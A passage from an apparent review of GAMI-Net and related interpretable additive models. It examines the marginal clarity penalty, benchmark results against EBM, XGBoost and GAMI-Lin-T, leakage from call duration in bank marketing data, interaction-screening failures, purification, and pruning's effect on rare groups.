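Ω(hⱼ, fⱼₖ) = | (1/n) Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) |

The sum runs over the n observations. Both functions have a mean of zero, so Ω is the size of their covariance. Training adds up Ω over every pairing of an interaction with the main effect of one of its two variables, multiplies the total by a strength λ, and adds the result to the prediction error. In the version with two lines and a saddle, Ω is zero. If half of each line moved into the surface, Ω would be 1/192 for each variable, and moving those halves back would reduce the penalty.

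The penalty is weaker than the condition that Lengerich and colleagues impose, which requires every row and column of the heatmap to average zero. GAMI-Net compares the surface only with main effects that are in the model. Suppose x₁ keeps its linear main effect, x₂ has no main effect, and the surface is ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). Weak heredity allows this and Ω is zero, yet the heatmap contains the entire main effect of x₂. This is unlikely because the first training stage would normally find the linear effect of x₂ and keep it, so separating main effects from interactions depends on the training procedure as well as the penalty.

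The strength λ also matters. On a bank marketing dataset, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the total Ω from 1.51 to 0.03 and left the AUC practically unchanged (93.34% and 93.33%). Raising it to 1 reduced the AUC to 91.85%, close to the 91.53% of a GAM without interactions. The strong penalty may well have shrunk the interactions, since that also lowers Ω. Separating the components should in principle not reduce accuracy, because it only moves content between them.

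### A synthetic function and two real datasets

Yang and colleagues compared GAMI-Net with six other models. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and 20% of the rest for validation, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They gave EBM 20 interactions and left its other settings at their defaults. For XGBoost and the random forest, they used 500 trees and tuned the maximum depth.

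Their synthetic outcome depends on 6 of 100 variables:

y = 8(x₁ − ½)² + 0.1·exp(−8x₂ + 4) + 3·sin(2πx₃x₄) + 5·exp(−2(2x₅ − 1)² − ½[15x₆ + 12(2x₅ − 1)² − 13]²) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so 1 is the floor for the root mean squared error (RMSE). The table gives results for 10,000 observations with uniformly distributed inputs and for two real datasets. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

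| Model | Synthetic function (RMSE) | Bank marketing (AUC, %) | Hourly bike rentals (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMI-Net | 1.044 | 93.33 | 53.68 |
| EBM | 1.799 | 93.16 | 57.48 |
| GAM with splines | 2.450 | 91.53 | 100.22 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 3.103 | 90.60 | 159.09 |
| XGBoost | 1.634 | 93.01 | 42.33 |
| Random forest | 1.822 | 91.98 | 65.69 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.615 | 92.29 | 43.35 |

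On the synthetic function, GAMI-Net kept exactly the right components, six main effects and two interactions. (The variables x₃ to x₆ also have main effects because their interactions contain them, just as the product x₁x₂ contains main effects of x₁ and x₂.) It also had the lowest error in every other combination of sample size and input distribution tested.

However, the function has the same form as GAMI-Net. It is a smooth sum of main effects and pairwise interactions, and nearly all of the variables are irrelevant, which is where pruning helps most. XGBoost has to learn this structure from the data. EBM is also additive, but it doesn't prune, so it kept all 100 main effects and 20 interactions, and the irrelevant ones accounted for more than a tenth of the total importance. The comparison shows that pruning and smooth curves help when the true function is sparse and smooth, but the function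 behind a real dataset may be neither.

Some of the EBM results are also odd. At the three smaller sample sizes, EBM's reported test error has a standard deviation of 0.000 over ten repetitions, which is unlikely if the runs were independent. With 10,000 observations, EBM's error was 1.155 on the training data, 1.211 on the validation data and 1.799 on the test data. A model not trained on the validation data should have about the same error on it as on the test data. The real datasets show the same pattern, so EBM was probably trained on the validation data. This does not invalidate its test scores, since GAMI-Net also used the validation data to decide when to stop training and what to prune, but it does mean that EBM's validation scores don't measure how well it predicts new data.

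The bank marketing task is to predict which of 45,211 clients subscribed to a term deposit after a bank telephoned to sell them one. Moro, Rita and Cortez (2014) contributed the data to a public repository as *Bank Marketing*. GAMI-Net and EBM perform about equally well on this task. GAMI-Net leads by 0.17 percentage points, about half the standard deviation of either score, and would have been slightly behind with λ at 0.2 instead of 0.1. Yang and colleagues prefer GAMI-Net's plots because EBM's curve for age, unlike GAMI-Net's, fluctuates sharply above 80.

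The most important variable in the GAMI-Net model is the duration of the call, which the bank can't know before calling and learns only when it also knows the outcome. According to the notes on a later version of the data, reproduced in R Documentation's *bank {nlpred}*, a realistic predictive model should leave this variable out. The R script *Bank marketing dataset* omits duration by default to avoid leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the inputs. Every model in the comparison used duration, so the AUCs of around 93% overstate how well a bank could predict outcomes when choosing whom to call.

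A readable model makes this problem easy to notice, because duration is at the top of the list with its curve beside it. But someone still has to ask whether the bank would know the duration in time to use it. Yang and colleagues report duration as the top variable without comment. An importance ranking for XGBoost would probably have exposed the problem too, so this example is a weak argument for intrinsic interpretability in particular.

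In the bike data, the outcome is the number of rentals in each of 17,379 hours. The plots make sense, with demand peaking around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and the hour interacting with whether it is a working day. Interactions matter a great deal here, since GAMI-Net's error is little more than half that of the GAM. XGBoost's error is 21% lower than GAMI-Net's. This may be because the limit of 20 interactions excluded useful pairs, as all 20 survived pruning, or because demand depends on interactions among three variables. The paper does not test either explanation.

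The GAMI-Net paper also reports results without the heredity rule. The error on the synthetic function rose from 1.044 to 1.045, and the scores on the real datasets did not change. The paper concludes that heredity does not reduce accuracy, but these are easy cases for the rule. Every variable in the synthetic interactions has a main effect. In the bike model, 9 of the 12 variables kept their main effects, so the rule excluded only 3 of 66 pairs. A fair test would need an interaction between two variables with no main effects.

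### Twenty more datasets

The paper's broadest evidence comes from 20 regression datasets with 500 to 20,640 observations. GAMI-Net's reported test error is lower than EBM's on 11 datasets, equal on one and higher on eight. In 11 of the 19 untied cases, the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of GAMI-Net's error across repetitions. Yang and colleagues write that it is hard to say which will do better in practice. They expect GAMI-Net to do better where the true curves are smooth, and EBM where the curves have steps.

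GAMI-Net beats XGBoost in 13 comparisons and loses in 7, a good result for a model that one can read in full. But some of the losses are large. XGBoost's error is 9% lower on California house prices and 46% lower on a Parkinson's disease dataset. Restricting interactions to pairs may reduce accuracy in cases like these, although the paper doesn't investigate whether higher-order interactions are the cause.

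Dataset size also seems to matter. GAMI-Net has the lowest error of the seven models on four datasets (tied with EBM on one), none with more than 4,177 observations. On each of the six largest datasets, which have at least 8,885 observations, at least one of XGBoost, the random forest and the ordinary network is more accurate than GAMI-Net. Six datasets are not many, and beating all three models at once is a demanding standard. Still, the pattern fits the explanation Lou and colleagues gave for the success of their own models. If simple models do well because data are too scarce to estimate complicated functions, their advantage should shrink as data accumulate, and a large bank may have millions of loans.

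## How the models fared in later tests (2022–2026)

Sudjianto's group at Wells Fargo tried GAMI-Net on samples closer in size to a bank's. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) compared it with EBM, XGBoost and the group's own new model, GAMI-Lin-T. Sudjianto and Zhang, two of the paper's five authors, had helped design GAMI-Net, so the group had a stake in two of the four models.

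GAMI-Lin-T has the same additive form as GAMI-Net and EBM. Like EBM, it adds up many small trees, but each branch ends in a sloping or bent line instead of a constant. Hu, Chen and colleagues introduced an earlier version, GAMI-Tree, in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022).

### Four simulated functions

Hu and colleagues simulated 30 normally distributed inputs, limited to the range from −2.5 to 2.5. Ten determine the outcome. Another ten have no effect of their own, but in half of the simulations their correlation with the first ten and with each other is 0.5. The last ten are independent of the other 20. Each dataset has 50,000 or 500,000 observations, half of them for training. The noise variance is 0.25, so no model can have a lower expected mean squared error than that.

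The four functions share the same main effects (lines, parabolas and hinges) and differ in their interactions:

- Model 1 adds 0.2xⱼxₖ for all 45 pairs of the ten inputs that matter.
- Model 2 adds eight interactions of various shapes.
- Model 3 adds four interactions, two of them made of sine waves.
- Model 4 adds six products and two three-way interactions, which no pairwise model can represent in full.

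Hu and colleagues tuned XGBoost and EBM but used fixed settings for GAMI-Net after consulting its designers. They allowed each additive model 45 interactions in Model 1, which is the true number, and ten in the others. The table gives some of the test errors, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Function | Correlation | Observations | GAMI-Net | GAMI-Lin-T | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
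| Model 1 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.290 | 0.318 | 0.891 | 0.658 |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.690 | 0.454 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 50,000 | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.321 | 0.441 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 500,000 | 0.256 | 0.260 | 0.263 | 0.311 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.460 | 0.286 | 0.505 | 0.476 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.445 | 0.271 | 0.461 | 0.328 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 500,000 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.570 | 0.337 |
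| Model 4 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.335 | 0.337 | 0.764 | 0.386 |

On Model 1 with correlated inputs and 50,000 observations, GAMI-Net's error is 0.04 above the floor, compared with 0.41 for XGBoost and 0.64 for EBM. EBM can represent this function as well as GAMI-Net can, so the difference between them comes from the fitting. If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.5, their product x₁x₂ averages 0.5x₁² at any given value of x₁. A model that fits main effects first will therefore learn a parabola in x₁ that isn't in the true function. EBM then keeps its main effects fixed and fits the interactions to the residuals. GAMI-Net retrains all the effects together at the end, which gives it a chance to remove the parabola, and GAMI-Lin-T alternates between fitting main effects and interactions for up to five rounds.

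Model 4 includes three-way interactions, which the three additive models leave out. With uncorrelated inputs, XGBoost performs far better than all three. With correlated inputs, GAMI-Net and GAMI-Lin-T beat XGBoost, which surprised Hu and colleagues. Their explanation is that correlation makes part of a three-way interaction look like main effects and pairwise interactions, which the additive models can fit.

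### Interactions that FAST misses

On Model 3 with correlated inputs, ten times as much data barely helps GAMI-Net. Its error falls from 0.460 to 0.445, while XGBoost's falls to 0.328 and GAMI-Lin-T's to 0.271. The problem is FAST, the four-quadrant screen that chooses which pairs GAMI-Net will model. It overlooks both of these terms:

0.5·sin(πx₅)·sin(πx₆) and 0.5·sin(π(x₇ + x₈))

The product of sines is a checkerboard of hills and hollows, each one unit wide. Any large quadrant contains several of both, so the surface averages close to zero there. With uncorrelated inputs, the best four quadrants account for only about 3% of this surface's variance, compared with 56% for the saddle (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) with uniform inputs. The two missing terms have a combined variance of about 0.19. Adding that to the noise gives 0.44, so nearly all of GAMI-Net's excess error comes from two surfaces that it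 never fitted.

More data does solve the problem when the inputs are uncorrelated. GAMI-Net's error then falls from 0.431 to 0.256, probably because pairs that don't interact score near zero in a large sample, so even a weak interaction ranks in the top ten. But correlation can make a pair seem to interact when it doesn't. If x₁ interacts strongly with x₂, and x₁₁ is correlated with x₂, then x₁ will also seem to interact with x₁₁. Hu and colleagues found that such surrogate pairs displaced two real interactions from the list in Model 2. The same thing probably happens in Model 3, since a larger sample makes a surrogate pair's score more precise but no smaller.

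FAST may not be the whole explanation, though, because EBM also uses it and scored 0.321 on the small uncorrelated sample, where GAMI-Net scored 0.431. Hu and colleagues also limited GAMI-Net's list to ten pairs, half its default of 20, and a longer list might have included the missing pairs.

GAMI-Lin-T replaces FAST with a finer screen. For each pair of variables, it fits a small tree that splits on one variable and models the other with a bent line in each branch, then swaps the variables and keeps the better fit. It also repeats the screening in every round. In Model 2, the two interactions missed in the first round ranked highest in the second, because the model had already accounted for the strong interactions, leaving nothing for their surrogates to explain. Lou and colleagues had defended FAST's crude quadrants on the grounds that modeling every pair properly would take a great deal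 of computation. That argument is weaker now, because Hu and colleagues screened all pairs of 50 variables in about 2 seconds on 100,000 observations and in about a minute on 10 million.

### One million mortgages

The same paper also tests the models on one million observations of real home loans. The models used more than 50 variables to predict whether a loan would be in trouble at a future date, for instance through bankruptcy or 180 days of missed payments. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.861, GAMI-Lin-T 0.856, EBM 0.853 and GAMI-Net 0.850, each with a standard deviation of 0.003 over ten splits. GAMI-Net was also last on log loss, which measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

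Hu and colleagues call these results comparable, which is fair for EBM and GAMI-Net. However, they write in the abstract that GAMI-Lin-T and GAMI-Net are "both generally better than EBM". This holds in the simulations with a continuous outcome, where GAMI-Net had a lower error than EBM in 15 of 16 settings, but three of the four functions have exactly the form that GAMI-Net assumes. In the simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, the AUCs of all the models were very close. Default is also a yes-or-no outcome, and GAMI-Net came last on the one real dataset.

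The screen was again part of the problem. Many of the ten pairs it selected for GAMI-Net involved late delinquency, a status that applies to only 0.2% of the observations. Pruning removed four of these, and the final model had no interaction between unemployment and credit score, so a rise in unemployment shifts the log-odds of trouble equally for borrowers with strong and weak credit. This is a serious limitation in a model meant for stress testing. Hu and colleagues report that a longer list of candidates recovered the missing pairs and improved GAMI-Net's performance, but they don't give the improved score.

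### Purification and monotonicity

GAMI-Lin-T also separates main effects from interactions more strictly than GAMI-Net, whose marginal clarity penalty only discourages overlap during training. GAMI-Lin-T removes the overlap after training, in a step called purification. For each fitted surface fⱼₖ, Hu and colleagues find the curves hⱼ(xⱼ) and hₖ(xₖ) whose sum comes closest to it, subtract them from the surface, and add them to the main effects, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

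Purification also works on the surface ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which GAMI-Net does not penalize when the model has no main effect for x₂. It moves the first term to the main effect of x₂ and leaves the second as the interaction. Lengerich and colleagues purify a surface by repeatedly subtracting row and column averages, while Hu and colleagues estimate the curves for both variables at once. Purification needs only the values of the fitted surface, so a bank could apply it to GAMI-Net as well.

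Purification made a visible difference on the mortgage data. One variable is the horizon, the number of quarters between the account data and the date of the prediction. In GAMI-Net and EBM, part of its main effect remained in its interaction with early delinquency, so its own curve looked too flat. Horizon was the seventh most important main effect in GAMI-Lin-T and the tenth in GAMI-Net. But purification can't settle every ambiguity. Hu and colleagues note that when two inputs are strongly correlated, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether an effect is an interaction between them or a curve in one of them.

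GAMI-Net itself gained a monotonicity penalty in its PyTorch software package. If the prediction g ought to rise with xⱼ, training adds a charge of

max(−∂g/∂xⱼ, 0)

The penalty is zero for an upward slope and 0.2 for a slope of −0.2. Because g is the entire prediction, the penalty covers interactions as well as the main-effect curve. A bank could use it to address a finding like the one in the LendingClub model, where extremely high credit scores seemed to count against applicants. But it is a soft penalty, so small violations can remain. The bank should first find out why the curve dips, since the penalty would flatten the dip even if the effect were real.

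### Tests by an outside group

The most informative outside test is *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* by Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022). They compared five additive models, including GAMI-Net and the enhanced xNN, with six common models on twelve datasets of 205 to 103,904 observations, using five-fold cross-validation. They left nearly all settings at their defaults or at the values the designers recommended.

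The seven classification tasks are scored by F1, which combines precision and recall (higher is better), and the five regression tasks by prediction error (lower is better). The ranks in parentheses are out of all eleven models.

| Dataset | GAMI-Net | Enhanced xNN | EBM | Linear or logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classification (F1)* | | | | | |
| Water safety | 0.634 (3) | 0.632 (5) | 0.631 | 0.464 | 0.642 |
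| Stroke | 0.928 (tied 2) | 0.927 (tied 9) | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Telecom customers leaving | 0.799 (tied 2) | 0.787 (7) | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| FICO credit | 0.728 (1) | 0.708 (9) | 0.725 | 0.718 | 0.710 |
| Adult income | 0.856 (4) | 0.851 (6) | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Bank marketing | 0.893 (tied 6) | 0.899 (tied 1) | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.899 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.934 (8) | 0.951 (4) | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
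| *Regression (error)* | | | | | |
| Car prices | 1.001 (10) | 0.129 (7) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Student grades | 1.000 (8) | 1.390 (11) | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.800 |
| Violent crime | 0.388 (7) | 0.511 (9) | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| Bike rentals | 0.145 (7) | 0.114 (6) | 0.060 | 0.499 | 0.041 |
| California housing | 0.266 (8) | 0.223 (5) | 0.181 | 0.352 | 0.163 |

GAMI-Net is good at classification. It has the best score on the FICO credit data, and its average rank over the seven tasks, 4.3, is the third best of the eleven models. The enhanced xNN has an average rank of 6.1. Both do badly on regression, with average ranks of 8.0 for GAMI-Net and 7.6 for the enhanced xNN, compared with 2.0 for EBM.

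GAMI-Net's additive form can't explain these regression results, because linear regression, a special case of that form, beats GAMI-Net on car prices, student grades and crime. Judging by the scores, Zschech and colleagues standardized the outcomes, in which case a model that always predicts the mean has an error of about 1. By that measure, GAMI-Net seems to have learned almost nothing from the car and student data, so the training probably failed. Those two datasets are tiny, with 205 and 649 observations, but the bike data cover 17,379 hours of rentals. On the same bike data, Yang and colleagues had measured a lower error for GAMI-Net than for EBM, even though they gave EBM 20 interactions and Zschech and colleagues gave it only 10. The reversal must come from the settings, the software version or the preparation of the data, and an ordinary user could easily run into the same problem.

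GAMI-Net is also slow to train. On the bank marketing data, a training run took 777 seconds on average, compared with 63 for the enhanced xNN, 9.5 for EBM and half a second for XGBoost. Slow training matters more for a readable model, because people want to refit it after they spot something wrong in a plot.

Zschech and colleagues also examined the plots for the income data. They judged GAMI-Net's smooth curves easy to understand, but the enhanced xNN's output hardly interpretable when many inputs feed one curve. They did not test whether users agreed.

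Results from default settings don't show how well each model could do with careful tuning. The same team, with one new member, addressed this in a larger study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which compared seven additive models with seven common ones on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs. They again found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But that conclusion is about additive models as a group, so EBM's results alone could support it even if GAMI-Net did poorly.

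Several 2026 papers test EBM but not GAMI-Net. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) uses EBM and NODE-GAM, an additive model made of trees trained by gradient descent. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBM has the best average rank of six models on 40 datasets, at 2.75, compared with 2.80 for the boosted-tree program LightGBM. This is good evidence for additive models but not for fitting them with neural networks.

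Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, cite GAMI-Net without running it, but their results show how much call duration had inflated the bank marketing scores. They removed that variable from a fuller version of the data, and XGBoost then had an AUC of 82.1% and EBM without interactions had 80.7%. Both had scored about 93% in the GAMI-Net paper.

There are also newer models than the black boxes Yang and colleagues used for comparison. *OmniTabBench* (2026) tests eight models, chosen because earlier work had reported them at or near the state of the art. One is TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zschech and colleagues included such a model, so the gap between GAMI-Net's accuracy and the best available may have grown.

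### Rare groups

GAMI-Net prunes components to keep the model short, which could harm small groups of people. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), which Zschech and colleagues cite, Chang and colleagues found that additive models using few variables can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. GAMI-Net's 1% rule could do this. Suppose including a variable would halve the model's loss for one applicant in 200 and make no difference for the rest. If every applicant's loss is the same without the variable, including it lowers the average by only 0.25%, so GAMI-Net drops it.

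The mortgage data may contain a real case. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that late delinquency interacts with the prediction horizon, and GAMI-Net pruned four interactions involving late delinquency. They don't report whether its predictions for borrowers with late delinquencies got worse.

Pruning can also hide bias. If the model drops a variable, correlated variables may take over its effect, and a reviewer will no longer see that the effect is linked to the dropped variable. On the income data, Zschech and colleagues noticed that GAMI-Net relied mostly on a single variable, which may have absorbed part of the others' effect.

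The best reply is that keeping everything misleads in a different way. In the simulations by Hu and colleagues, EBM gave some importance to variables that had no effect, while GAMI-Net gave most of them exactly zero. A bank can also lower the tolerance, refit the model and see which components return, and it can measure the error separately for each group it cares about. These checks answer the objection for a bank that runs them. But the default rule uses only the average loss, so a bank that skipped them would see no sign of the problem in the finished plots.

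### Surfaces that are hard to check

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and surfaces in today's additive models are too irregular to compare with what experts know, so even an exact plot is of little use for judging whether the model is right. Koike's alternative has 15 components, each a single lopsided, bell-shaped hill or hollow over two variables.

The simplicity makes the model somewhat less accurate. On bike rentals, Koike's model has an error of 66.0, much better than EBM without interactions (99.8) but worse than EBM with them (49.4). On California housing, its error is 0.589, compared with 0.550 for EBM without interactions and 0.462 with them.

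Koike's evidence comes from EBM, NODE-GAM and a third tree-based model, not from GAMI-Net, and the criticism applies less to GAMI-Net. It keeps at most 20 surfaces by default. Hu and colleagues found its surfaces smoother than those of the tree-based models, and drew each one as a few curves, each with the second variable fixed at a different value, which is easier to read than a heatmap.

Koike's simpler shapes can overlap, which makes more work for the reader. In the example model of Titanic survival, one component raises the odds for women in first class, and another raises them again for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. A reader has to add up several plots to learn the effect of being a woman, whereas GAMI-Net has a separate main effect for each variable it keeps. Still, a smooth surface can have several peaks that no expert could confirm or reject. Koike did not test either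 kind of plot on users, so it is unclear which would help a reviewer find more errors.
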